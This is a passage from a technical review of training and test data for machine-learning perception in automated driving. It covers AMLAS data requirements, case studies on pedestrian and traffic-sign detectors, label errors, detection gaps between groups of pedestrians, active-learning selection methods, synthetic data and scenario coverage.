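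AMLAS does not specify how many training examples are enough. Paterson and colleagues consider it ideal to have the same number of examples for every class, but accept that examples of safety-critical classes are often hard to obtain. They ask only for enough examples of each class to meet the safety requirements. Developers have to justify the number they use.

### Balance and real-world frequency

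A dataset can rarely be both balanced, with similar numbers of each class, and frequency-matched, with classes in the proportions that the car will meet on the road. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a frequency-matched set of 100,000 pedestrians contains about 100 wheelchair users, which is little data for training or testing. If the detector misses 10 of the 100, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%. With 500 misses among 5,000 wheelchair users, the range narrows to between 9% and 11%.

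A balanced test set does not directly give the failure rate on the road, but developers can calculate it if they know the real proportions:

overall miss rate = Σ *w*ᵍ × *m*ᵍ,

where *m*ᵍ is the miss rate for group *g* and *w*ᵍ is that group's share of the pedestrians on the road. A safety case may therefore need balanced data to train the network and to measure each *m*ᵍ, and frequency data to supply each *w*ᵍ. The calculation works only if the examples within each group are typical of that group.

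Verification data need not meet that condition. Paterson and colleagues allow them to be unbalanced and incomplete, and expect them to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems.

### From a vehicle requirement to a list of images

The four properties become specific only when developers connect them to a hazard. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts with one requirement on the whole vehicle: it must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The operational design domain covers British roads in daylight and variable weather.

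They then work out how early the detector has to find the pedestrian. They assume a car at 60 km/h that loses about 20 km/h per second on a damp road, and put the comfortable stopping distance at around 50 metres. At that rate the car would actually stop in three seconds and 25 metres. They do not explain the other 25 metres, which the car would cover in 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h. Other requirements on the detector follow from the design of the car. For example, the downstream software ignores a change that lasts a single frame, so the detector is allowed to miss a pedestrian in one frame out of five.

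Each requirement on the detector leads to requirements on the data. Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD against these data requirements. JAAD is a public dataset of videos filmed from inside cars during 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe.

| The detector must | So the data must | In JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away | Show pedestrians over the full range of distances | Most pedestrians are very close to the car |
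| Place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position | Have boxes that enclose the whole person and are at most 10% too large in any dimension | Little information on how anyone checked the boxes |
| Miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five | Label every pedestrian correctly | The same lack of information |
| Work in all situations within the domain | Cover British crossings, pedestrians, weather and light | No pelican crossings, fog, sunsets or running pedestrians |
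| Work despite defined component failures | Show the effects of failures, such as a scratched lens | No such examples |

JAAD met the requirements on the camera's resolution and position, but it included no people with disabilities and lacked variety in skin colour and ethnicity. It also had nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket, which the researchers considered important for the British climate. They concluded that JAAD was insufficient for a safety case but useful for exploring what the requirements should be.

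They also trained a detector on JAAD and calculated its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over confidence thresholds from strict (few false detections) to lenient (many). The rate was 29.0% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, 46.8% for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall, and 7.5% for unobstructed pedestrians between 200 and 400 pixels tall.

The high miss rate for small figures could be due to the dataset having few distant pedestrians, or to distant people occupying fewer pixels, which makes them harder to detect whatever the training data. Separating these explanations would require a second network trained on more distant pedestrians. The snow result is also hard to interpret. The miss rate for small, unobstructed pedestrians in snow was 39.3%, lower than in the dataset as a whole. But the snow in these videos was on the ground, not falling,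 and most of the videos came from one of only five locations, so the figure may reflect a few easy streets more than the effect of snow.

The main strength of this approach is that it exposes gaps before anyone trains a network. Its weakness is that all five completeness requirements rely on the word "sufficient". Two reviewers could disagree about whether 200 pedestrians in fog are sufficient, and they could not use the requirement to decide.

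### German traffic signs for a British car

The traffic-sign detector that Hawkins uses to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800 has a similar mismatch between its data and where it will be used. The car will drive in the United Kingdom, but the dataset's roughly 52,000 images, in 43 classes, come from German roads. One data requirement is that all signs in the images must be British, and the developers meet it by removing the images with irrelevant signs. This makes the dataset more relevant but not more complete, because it still lacks British signs that have no German counterpart.

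Another relevance requirement is that the images represent those from the car's own camera. The developers used a different camera, which they justify by its comparable performance and identical resolution. The requirement also covers the camera's position on the vehicle, which the published check does not mention. For accuracy, the developers trained the labellers to mark partly hidden signs and inspected a random sample of the boxes, but Hawkins gives no error rate.

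The most ambitious requirement is completeness, which means having examples of every viable combination of six features: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Under AMLAS, the data should be complete for every class, and with 43 classes the total exceeds 74,000, more than the number of images. Some combinations are impossible on a real road, but the rest would still have very few images each. Hawkins reports a shortfall in a single feature, heavy rain, which the developers filled with synthetic images, but a dataset can pass a check of each feature separately and still have no images for most combinations.

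Hawkins presents the example as one iteration of a process that would normally need several, and the example does not address every requirement of the specification. Its only performance result is on artificial haze and does not show how well the detector would recognise British signs.

### SMIRK: a complete specification in a simulator

Developers who generate their own data can avoid some of these compromises. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, a detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural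 single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The team adapted the crossing requirements and replaced "sufficient" with definite ranges, such as distances from 10 to 100 metres and every viewing angle of an upright person. They ran each of eight human figures through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, for a total of 4,928. They also added 100 scenarios with basic shapes such as cubes and cones.

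Even this specification does not fully match its data. One requirement covers pedestrians from standing still to running at 15 km/h, but the listed speeds start at one metre per second, so no figure stands still. Another requires all types of pedestrian in the domain. The team divided the figures between three datasets to keep training and testing independent, which left two men and one woman in the development data and put the only child and the only construction worker in the verification data.

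This division also affects the balance of the data. Borg and colleagues compared the full dataset with Swedish statistics on pedestrians. They aimed for proportions close to those in deadly accidents, then raised the share of women to reduce possible gender bias. The table adds the proportions in the development data. Its last column applies each row's proportions to the detector's miss rates on the verification images. Without the anomaly detector, these rates were 6.1% for the child, 0.08% for the man and 0.11% for the woman.

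| Source of the proportions | Children and young adults | Men | Women | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish population | 23% | 39% | 38% | 1.5% |
| Accidents | 27% | 31% | 42% | 1.7% |
| Deadly accidents | 12% | 57% | 31% | 0.8% |
| Full SMIRK dataset | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 0.8% |
| SMIRK development data | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0.09% |

Nearly all the misses of the child occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the range the requirements cover, so the last column illustrates the effect of weighting and does not estimate a real risk. It also shows that "real-world frequency" can mean several things. A team that weights by accidents and a team that weights by deaths would report rates that differ by a factor of two for the same detector. A team that tested only on the types in its development data would hardly notice a problem.

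Within 80 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in only 210 of about 158,000 verification images, although none of the three pedestrian figures had appeared in its training data. However, it produced false positives in 0.21% of images, above the limit of 0.1%. The anomaly detector lowered this rate to 0.015% but raised the number of missed pedestrians to 2,972.

Almost all the additional misses involved the construction worker. Misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600, and he is the only man in the verification data. His work clothes probably differed too much from the casual and business clothes the system was trained on. His absence from the development data cannot be the whole explanation, because the child was also absent and misses of the child rose only from 4,126 to 4,329. Still, the result suggests that a gap in the data can weaken both the detector and the operation-time measure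 that protects it.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but it meets one of them only under the looser limit used in the test. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, while the test allowed 3%. With the anomaly detector on, the rate was 2.3%. The braking tests were more reassuring, since SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker. Two scenarios ended in collisions because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

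The team reports other gaps. The background hardly varies apart from moving clouds, so the detector learned from very few kinds of non-pedestrian object. The simulator's only children are boys, and its only road workers are men. All pedestrians share one radar signature. The anomaly detector is so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off below 10 metres. The team has not systematically analysed which parts of the safety case would apply to a real vehicle.

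### Wrong and imprecise labels

SMIRK's labels come from the simulator, which tracks the position of every pixel of a pedestrian. For images of real roads, people draw the bounding boxes, and their mistakes affect both training and testing. An unlabelled pedestrian in the training data counts as background, so training lowers the network's confidence in something it should detect. In the test data, the same omission makes a correct detection count as a false positive.

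Missing labels do the most harm when the labellers and the network overlook the same people. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are half hidden. The labellers overlook 40 of the half-hidden ones. The network misses 30 of those 40, 30 of the other 60, and 20 of the 900 pedestrians in plain view. Its true miss rate is 8% (80 of 1,000), but the measured rate is 5.2% (50 of 960) because the test includes only labelled pedestrians. More images labelled the same way would not correct the figure.

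Imprecise boxes have a smaller effect that developers can calculate. Gauerhof and colleagues allow a labelled box to be 10% too large in each dimension. A detection that outlines the pedestrian perfectly then has an intersection over union of 1 ÷ (1.1 × 1.1), or 0.83, with the label. It passes at the usual threshold of 0.5 but would fail at 0.9. Exact labels can also cause a reasonable detection to count as a false positive. This happened in one SMIRK image, probably because a single visible pixel below a pedestrian's arm made the true box much larger.

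The crossing, traffic-sign and SMIRK examples all include requirements on label accuracy, but none measures how many more pedestrians or signs a network misses because of wrong labels. That would require training networks on the same images with either corrected or uncorrected labels, then testing them all against corrected labels.

### Detection gaps between groups of pedestrians

Several studies have compared how often detectors miss different groups of people, but few examine the cause. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites one causal claim in its related work. Kim and colleagues attributed poor generalisation in multispectral pedestrian detectors, which combine several kinds of camera image, to an imbalanced dataset, but this claim does not concern a gap between groups of people. The related work also cites Yang and colleagues'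 finding that visual recognition models perform worse on under-represented classes. This is an association, and rare classes may also be harder to recognise.

The largest set of measurements comes from *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight pre-trained detectors on 8,311 images from four real-world datasets. Two people independently labelled the gender and age of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obstructed, with high agreement.

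| Comparison | Labels | Average gap in the undetected proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 20,115 | 20.14%, with children missed more |
| Women and men | 16,070 | 1.19% |
| Darker and lighter skin | 3,513 | 0.44% |

The average gap for gender is small, but it was larger at night, when the detectors missed women more often than men. The small gap for skin tone is also inconclusive. Wilson and colleagues had earlier tested for skin-tone bias with two general object detectors on one dataset, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites evidence of higher miss rates for people with darker skin. Li and colleagues used more detectors, but their skin-tone labels also come from a single dataset, BDD100k, because the European ones contained too few people with dark skin. Even if the 3,513 people were split evenly between the groups and a detector missed 30% of them, the margin of error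 on the difference would be about three percentage points, so having too few people from a group in a dataset can hide a gap as well as cause one.

The age gap is large enough to take seriously, but the study does not show that a shortage of children in the training data caused it, because the researchers tested existing detectors without retraining them. Children are also shorter, which alone could produce a gap. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people who appear small in the image and 10% of those who appear large, regardless of age. If 70% of children and 20% of adults appear small, it will miss 31% of children and 16% of adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* checks whether gaps between groups persist in eight detection methods after accounting for the height of the bounding box. A gap that remains at equal height could come from the training data, but also from posture, clothing or the design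 of the network.

Adding images of children may help little if detectors miss children because the camera's resolution is too low. SMIRK's detector had no children in its development data, yet with the anomaly detector switched on, it found a single child crossing an empty simulated road in 99.4% of the images within 80 metres. This is an easy case, so it does not show that real detectors can do without images of children. To find out how much such images help, developers would have to train one set of networks with extra images of children and another with the same number of extra images of adults, then compare how often each set misses pedestrians of equal height.

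## Methods for choosing which driving data to label and train on

A team that wants to train on extra images of children, or of wheelchair users at dusk, first has to find those images. A car that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames in an hour. At one minute per frame, an annotator would need 600 hours to label them, and most would show ordinary traffic that the detector already handles. Successive frames are nearly identical, and cars drive the same streets repeatedly. Even driving a street in the opposite direction adds little to a set of laser scans, according to *LiDAR dataset distillation within bayesian active learning framework* (2022).

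Useful frames can be very rare. For the dataset *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had annotators go through 423,798 frames from 11 existing driving datasets and mark every instance of 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, deer and boat trailers. The annotators spent more than a minute on each image, and the project took eight months. Thirty of the classes appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images. A random sample of 10,000 of those images would include, on average, no more than about seven that show a given one of these 30 classes.

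Developers can search unlabelled frames for examples of a known weakness, or they can rank the frames by a score and label those at the top. If the score comes from the network they are training, the procedure is called active learning.

### Finding the gap first

Visual analytics helps a team find out what to search for. The earlier plot of pedestrians' height against detection quality, which pointed to cyclists, is drawn from a table with one row per labelled person. Each row gives the person's size and position in the image and the overlap between the predicted and true areas. A second table describes whole images, for instance by brightness and number of pedestrians. The analyst draws a box around suspicious points in the plot, and the tool opens the images they come from.

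To test whether the detector is weak on cyclists, the analyst should compare them with pedestrians of the same size in similar light, since the selected images may be darker. The analyst should also check the labels. If some annotators outlined only the rider and others included the bicycle, the overlap between detections and labels will be poor however well the detector works, and adding more images labelled the same way will not help. If the gap persists after these checks, the analyst can search for more images of cyclists over 200 pixels tall. The analyst can also search for images that show a missing combination of conditions from the operational design domain.

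Neither a plot nor a count of listed pedestrian types can reveal a type that is missing from the labelled data, such as riders of electric scooters. Scoring the unlabelled recordings can help find such gaps, although some scores also fail to detect them.

### The scoring rules

Most active learning follows the same loop:

1. Train a detector, or several, on the images labelled so far.
2. Run it on the unlabelled pool and compute a score for each image.
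3. Select a batch using the scores.
4. Have people label the batch and add it to the training set.
5. Train again, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

The methods differ mainly in steps 2 and 3. In **uncertainty sampling**, the team labels the images on which the detector is least sure. If the detector gives a probability *p* that a pedestrian is at some position in the image, the entropy is

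*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Binary entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. An image has many positions, so the team must combine their entropies into one score. If the team takes the maximum, a single odd patch can determine the image's score, while averaging or summing can favour some images merely because of how many objects they contain.

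**Ensemble disagreement** requires several detectors, which developers typically train from different random starting values. With *E* detectors, a probability *p*ₑ from each and an average probability *p̄*, the mutual information is

*MI* = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*E*) Σₑ *H*(*p*ₑ).

The first term is the uncertainty of the ensemble as a whole. The second is the average uncertainty of its members, so subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from their disagreement. If every detector outputs 0.5, the mutual information is zero. It is high when some detectors are confident that a pedestrian is present and others are confident that none is. Mutual information can also measure ensemble diversity.

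**Core-set selection** aims for variety. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images lie close together. The team first selects the unlabelled image *x* that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the labelled set *C*:

select the *x* with the largest value of min *d*(*x*, *c*), where the minimum is over all *c* in *C*.

It then adds *x* to *C*, recalculates the distances and selects the next image. Once one frame of a video is in the set, the frames around it score low. Sampling from different places and times takes less computation. *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024) cites evidence that such sampling improves 3D detection on nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

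**Rare-example mining by density** looks for objects with few neighbours anywhere in the recordings. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, take the detector's internal features *x* for each object it reports and train a second network, a normalizing flow, to estimate how common such features are. The flow learns an invertible function that turns *x* into a vector *z* with a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density of *x* then follows from

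log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det(d*z*/d*x*)|,

where the last term corrects for how much the function stretches or compresses the space around *x*. The rareness score is −log *p*(*x*).

**Resampling** changes how often the network trains on each labelled image. Under one common rule, an image whose rarest class appears in a fraction *f* of all images is repeated √(*t*/*f*) times if *f* is below a threshold *t*. With *t* at 1%, an image whose rarest class appears in 0.01% of images is used ten times in each pass through the data. This requires no new labelling, but the network trains repeatedly on the same few examples of a rare class, such as wheelchair users, and may learn details specific to those examples.

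Entropy and core-set selection are old methods that researchers still use as baselines, for example in *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026).

### Three frames scored by hand

Suppose a team has two detectors and can label only one of three frames. The first shows a distant pedestrian in heavy rain, so blurred that both detectors give a pedestrian score of 0.5. In the second, a man in a wheelchair comes out from behind a van at dusk, and the detectors give scores of 0.7 and 0.1. In the third, someone rides an electric scooter, and both detectors report an ordinary pedestrian with a score of 0.95. Scooters have become common in the recordings, but the labelled set is older and has none.

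For the wheelchair user, the average score is 0.4 and its entropy is 0.97. The entropies of the separate scores are 0.88 and 0.47, which average 0.675, so the mutual information is about 0.30. The distances and rareness values below are invented.

| Scoring rule | Walker in rain | Wheelchair user | Scooter rider | Frame to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average score | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | Walker |
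| Mutual information | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | Wheelchair user |
| Distance to the nearest labelled image | 2 | 4 | 9 | Scooter rider |
| Rareness, −log *p*(*x*) | 3 | 7 | 2 | Wheelchair user |
| Mutual information × distance | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | Wheelchair user |

Labelling the walker would probably teach the network least, because the rain has removed the information needed to recognise the walker. Only core-set selection picks the scooter rider, because neither detector is uncertain about the rider and scooters are too common in the pool to count as rare. The combined rule in the last row multiplies the core-set distance by an uncertainty score to avoid frames that are unusual but easy. It reduces the scooter rider's score to zero, even though the network has never trained on a scooter rider.

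### Results from 2020 to 2023

Before 2020, most tests of active learning for object detection used at most a few thousand images. At NVIDIA, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues used 847,000 training images and 33,000 test images in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020). They trained six detectors on 100,000 random images, used them to select 200,000 more, and trained a new detector on the result. Average precision, averaged over several object sizes, was 73.4 with random selection and 75.3 with selection by the maximum mutual information in each image. It fell to 68.0 when they selected the images that ranked lowest on the same measure, so the ranking does help separate more useful images from less useful ones.

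Each method selected the same number of images, but the number of labelled boxes differed. The randomly selected data contained 3.7 million boxes, and the data selected by mutual information contained 4.8 million. The best rule, which summed the entropy of every predicted box, scored 75.7, but its data contained 7.1 million boxes. Part of each gain may therefore come from having more labelled objects. A comparison at an equal number of boxes would have separated this effect from the effect of the selection method.

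The team also ran the loop for three rounds, selecting images by mutual information. One version selected only new images, while another could also reselect images already in the training set, which combines selection with resampling.

| Training images, repeats included | Random | New images only | Repeats allowed | Different images used when repeats were allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 277,000 |
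| 500,000 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 355,000 |
| 700,000 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 402,000 |

The advantage of selecting new images shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3. Much of this decline was inevitable, because any two sets of 700,000 images from a pool of 847,000 share at least 553,000. The last row is therefore weak evidence about selection from a much larger pool. The version with repeats improved in every round and beat a detector trained on the full dataset (69.0). However, the random baseline had no repeated images, and repeating the hard images in a random set might have produced some of the same gain without active learning. Random selection scored 73.4 in the first experiment but 67.7 here, apparently with the same number of images, so the scores are comparable only within each experiment.

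A second test was closer to real development. The team wanted better detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night and had 2 million unlabelled night images. Human experts picked 19,000 images, and an ensemble of eight detectors picked another 19,000. The team held back a tenth of each selection for testing and repeated the split three times. The table shows the improvement over the original detector in percentage points.

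| Class | Test images from both selections: experts | Test images from both selections: ensemble | Experts' test images only: experts | Experts' test images only: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Person | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Car | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The first pair of columns favours the ensemble because many of the test images resemble the ones it selected. The experts' images favour the experts for the same reason, and on those images the ensemble's lead nearly disappears for people but remains for bicycles. Both selections took about the same time to label. The experts tended to pick runs of similar frames from one video, so part of the ensemble's advantage may come from greater variety. A random sample of 19,000 night images would have been a useful third selection to compare.

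Jiang and colleagues tested rare-example mining on the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains 1,150 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They treated a tenth of the training data as already labelled and could label up to 1,268 more vehicle tracks, about 3% of those remaining. A track is one vehicle followed through a scene. They used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare ones.

| How the tracks were selected | Share of large vehicles among them |
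|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| By the variance of five detectors' scores | 13.7% |
| By variance, with distant and sparsely scanned vehicles removed | 24.6% |
| By density | 30.6% |

So density mining does find rare vehicles, but its measured effect on the detector depends on the comparison. A detector trained on the labelled tenth of the dataset, with automatic labels for the rest, had an average precision of 43.6 on large vehicles. Adding human labels for the mined tracks raised this by 31%, to about 57, close to the 60.2 of a detector trained on the fully labelled dataset. But the baseline had received no additional human labels. With 1,268 tracks labelled for each method, and without the stronger automatic labeller, average precision over all vehicles was 87.3 with random selection, 86.9 with variance and 88.2 with density. Density's gain of less than a point over random selection is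 plausible for a method aimed at a small minority of vehicles.

The best rule also depends on how repetitive the pool is. Academic benchmarks usually contain frames already picked for variety, and *Best Practices in Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation* (Mittal, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) points out that this selection is itself a form of annotation. The study compared the rules on Cityscapes, which consists of such frames, and on pools of 2,640 images from A2D2, a driving dataset with long runs of similar frames. The task was to assign a class to every pixel, and the score is mean intersection over union after labelling 30% of the pool, averaged over three runs.

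| Pool | Random | Entropy | Core-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 58.9 | 61.8 | 60.9 |
| A2D2, single random frames | 48.5 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| A2D2, each random frame with the next 21 | 44.5 | 46.1 | 46.7 |

Entropy did better on the varied pools and core-set selection on the repetitive one, probably because neighbouring frames have similar entropies, so selecting by entropy fills the batch with near-duplicates. The 0.6-point difference on the repetitive pool is small for three runs, but core-set selection was also slightly ahead on the other repetitive pools. Across all the pools, the better of the two rules beat random selection by 0.9 to 3.9 points. The researchers warn that with very small budgets the results vary so much that active learning may not help.

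### Searching with vision-language models

More recent methods use vision-language models, which are networks trained on images paired with text. Such a model can describe a frame in words, or place images and phrases in the same embedding space so that a developer can find relevant frames by typing "wheelchair". Its training data covers many more kinds of object than a driving detector's, so it may recognise objects that the detector misses.

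Ye, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *VLMine*, use a vision-language model to describe each image, reduce the description to keywords and count how often each keyword occurs in the whole pool. For detection, an image's novelty depends on its rarest keyword. A frame described as "street, car, pedestrian, wheelchair" ranks high because "wheelchair" is rare, however common the other words are. They prefer counting to asking the model whether a scene is unusual, because a scene that is unusual on the internet may be ordinary in the recordings. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) instead adds up the rarity of everything in the image and corrects for the length of the list, so that an image of a crowded street does not outrank one with a rare object merely because it contains many common objects.

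In Ye and colleagues' experiments on classifying everyday photographs, the two uncertainty scores were highly correlated but almost unrelated to the keyword score. An image that one uncertainty score misses is therefore one the other will probably miss too. To combine the scores without choosing weights, they select every image that no other image matches or beats on all the scores, remove those, and repeat with the rest. They report improvements of 10% to 50% over the baseline techniques across two photograph collections and the Waymo data.

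A controlled test gives a more modest result. Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, trained the same detector on different subsets of nuScenes, each a fifth of the dataset. One subset was entirely random, and the others were half random and half scenes in which a vision-language model had found selected types of object. The figures are average precision.

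| Training data | All classes | Bicycle | Motorcycle | Construction vehicle | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 43.3 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 8.8 | 59.7 |
| Half aimed at bicycles and motorcycles | 44.7 | 11.2 | 34.6 | 9.3 | 58.1 |
| Half aimed at bicycles and construction vehicles | 44.7 | 11.9 | 32.7 | 8.5 | 58.1 |
| Full dataset | 56.3 | 37.4 | 55.3 | 15.7 | 66.2 |

The targeted search helped with bicycles, which are easy to describe, but not with construction vehicles, a category that ranges from excavators to cement mixers and that the model often confused with trucks. Tsujimoto emphasises that the method reaches 80% of full performance with 20% of the data, but random selection reaches 77%. The detector is also far worse at finding bicycles than one trained on all the data. One reason may be that the search considered only unusual-looking objects and matched about 1,000 of them to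 the targets, while nuScenes has 11,859 labelled bicycle instances. The experiment did not include active learning, so it does not show whether the language model does better than an ensemble would.

People have marked every relevant frame in *SearchAD*, so it can be used to measure how much a text search misses. If a class appears in *K* images, a perfect search would return all of them in its first *K* results. The best model Embacher and colleagues tested without further training returned about 18% of them in the first *K*, averaged over the 90 classes. Searching with five example images worked worse than searching with text. Training one model on the labelled frames raised its mean average precision from 9.1% to 12.1%, still below the 14.3% of the best model without further training. Some searches for "medical staff" returned ambulances, and some for "fog" returned dirty windscreens.

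A team that searches its recordings for wheelchair users will therefore probably miss many of them. Those it finds may be the easy ones, since small and distant objects are especially hard to retrieve. A training set built this way could include many clearly visible wheelchair users but too few at the distances where a car needs to start braking.

Some search methods can also filter out unfamiliar objects by design. In one mode of *Language-Driven Active Learning for Diverse Open-Set 3D Object Detection* (2024), a vision-language model sorts samples into known classes, and the procedure discards any that fit none of them. According to the paper, this can remove the most unusual members of a known class, such as a pedestrian in a costume whom the model fails to recognise as a person.

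### Synthetic data for the remaining gaps

Sometimes the search fails because the recordings contain almost no examples, a scarcity that Burton counts among the factors that undermine safety measures. Developers can then generate images, such as the heavy-rain images in the traffic-sign example. Newer systems can also add whole objects. Many use a world model, a network trained on driving video that generates new video from instructions about what should be where.

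*M4World* (2026) applies this to trucks carrying trees. The researchers used a few clips of such trucks to adapt a world model trained on ordinary driving, generated more clips with it, and added these to the training data of a detector that locates objects on a top-down map. The detector found a substantially larger share of the trucks, while its average precision on ordinary scenes stayed about the same. Both measurements matter, because a detector can easily find more trucks by reporting them everywhere. However, the result covers only one kind of vehicle, and a truck with an odd load may be easier to generate convincingly than a person in a wheelchair half hidden by a van.

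To measure how well training on synthetic images transfers to real driving, developers have to test on real images that were not used to adapt the generator. They also need a baseline detector trained on the same few real clips, repeated as often as resampling allows, because those clips alone might produce much of the gain. If every synthetic frame contains the rare object, the network can learn to associate the object with slight flaws in the generated images, which real frames do not have. Adding synthetic frames of ordinary traffic prevents this, because the flaws then also appear without the object.

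*OpenLongTail* (2026) compares real and synthetic data for rare events such as work zones and uncommon vehicles by fine-tuning a driving model and letting it drive in a simulator. It reports a driving score and a collision rate, which are closer to safety than average precision is because they include what the car does after it perceives an object. But a better score in simulation does not establish that a detector will find more real objects, so the evidence on transfer remains limited for perception.

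### Noise, confident errors and losses elsewhere

An uncertain detection may be hard, rare or both. Jiang and colleagues call an example hard if the sensor data are too poor to identify it, as with a distant car hit by only a few laser pulses, and rare if the training set contains too little like it. More data should help with rare examples but not much with hard ones. To test this, they used the true labels to select the tracks on which the detector performed worst. Even with these labels, which would not normally be available before labeling, the method reached an average precision of 86.5 over all vehicles, compared with 87.3 for random selection.

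One filter kept only uncertain objects within 50 metres that contained more than 200 laser points. It nearly doubled the share of large vehicles among the selected tracks, but it also removes rare objects that are partly hidden. A man emerging from behind a van could have too few laser points to pass, and a team that relied on the filter would then not label him.

Selecting rare examples can also select label errors. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the labelled vehicles by density, the rarest included oversized trucks and trailers, but also boxes around loading ramps and a few plain labelling mistakes. Having people check the selected examples is therefore also a way to find label errors, but if the team resamples them unchecked, the network trains on each mistake more often than on a typical correct label.

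Confident errors are harder to deal with because nothing in the detector's output reveals them. The scooter rider in the worked example has a mutual information of zero, and adding more detectors trained on the same images might not change that. Density mining as Jiang and colleagues apply it scores only objects that the detector reports, so a person the detector misses gets no score. An embedding of the whole image, or a vision-language model's description, can still move such a frame to the top of the ranking. A team that wants to find what its detector overlooks therefore needs at least one signal that does not come from the detector.

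Improving detection of rare classes can also worsen detection of common ones, because within a fixed budget every scene chosen for its bicycles takes the place of another. In Tsujimoto's experiment, average precision on buses fell by 1.6 points when the search targeted bicycles and motorcycles. In the third round of Haussmann and colleagues' loop, the version with repeats scored 65.3 on bicycles, compared with 56.5 for random selection, but 91.9 on cars, compared with 92.3. Many teams would accept that trade-off, but they should check which cars the detector now misses. None of these tables includes the variation between repeated training runs, so the smaller changes may be chance.

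In some studies, selection methods hardly beat random selection. In *You Never Get a Second Chance To Make a Good First Impression* (2023), random selection beat every active learning method except one on SemanticKITTI, a dataset of laser scans from repetitive urban drives. In *Navya3DSeg* (2023), which also used laser scans, every method, including random selection, nearly matched the performance of the full dataset with 60% of the data. The other methods beat random selection only in the first steps.

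One likely cause is the starting set. The first network trains on a small sample, and if that sample is poor, the network scores the remaining data poorly. *You Never Get a Second Chance* reports that, in the first round, a carefully chosen starting set beat the best random one by 3.3 points and the worst by 9.7. Two random starts can therefore differ by more than six points, which is more than most of the gains that active learning studies report. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a similar effect for networks that plan the car's path directly from sensor data. With 30% of the data, the average collision rate of the planned paths was 0.37% under random selection, 0.23% when only the starting set was chosen carefully, and 0.21% under the full method.

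Developers who mine their recordings for training data should first set aside a random test sample, because the images they select will not match real-world frequencies. In Haussmann and colleagues' night test, the new detectors performed about as well as the old one on the original test set and improved only on the newly selected night images. A team testing only on the original set would have concluded that the 19,000 additional labels had achieved nothing. The selected images alone, however, would not have been enough to estimate how much safer the car had become on an average night.

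## How scenario coverage is measured and what it predicts

A team that mines its recordings for rare scenes also needs to know which kinds of scene are still missing, and usually measures this with scenario coverage. The team lists driving conditions, or combinations of them, and calculates the share of the list that appears in the dataset. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only alongside its list. The same dataset could cover all of a list that includes rain and darkness, but 60% of a longer list that adds low sun, spray and wet leaves.

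Coverage differs from both dataset size and representativeness. A million frames of one motorway at noon may cover only one combination of conditions. Representativeness concerns proportions, whereas a single image of fog is enough to cover fog, even in a city where fog accounts for a tenth of all driving. Completeness in the AMLAS sense requires the relevant conditions to be present, and coverage is one way to measure it. Code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that a set of software tests executes, reveals little about a perception network. The network runs nearly the same instructions for every image, so a single image can bring code coverage close to 100%.

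### From the design domain to attributes and values

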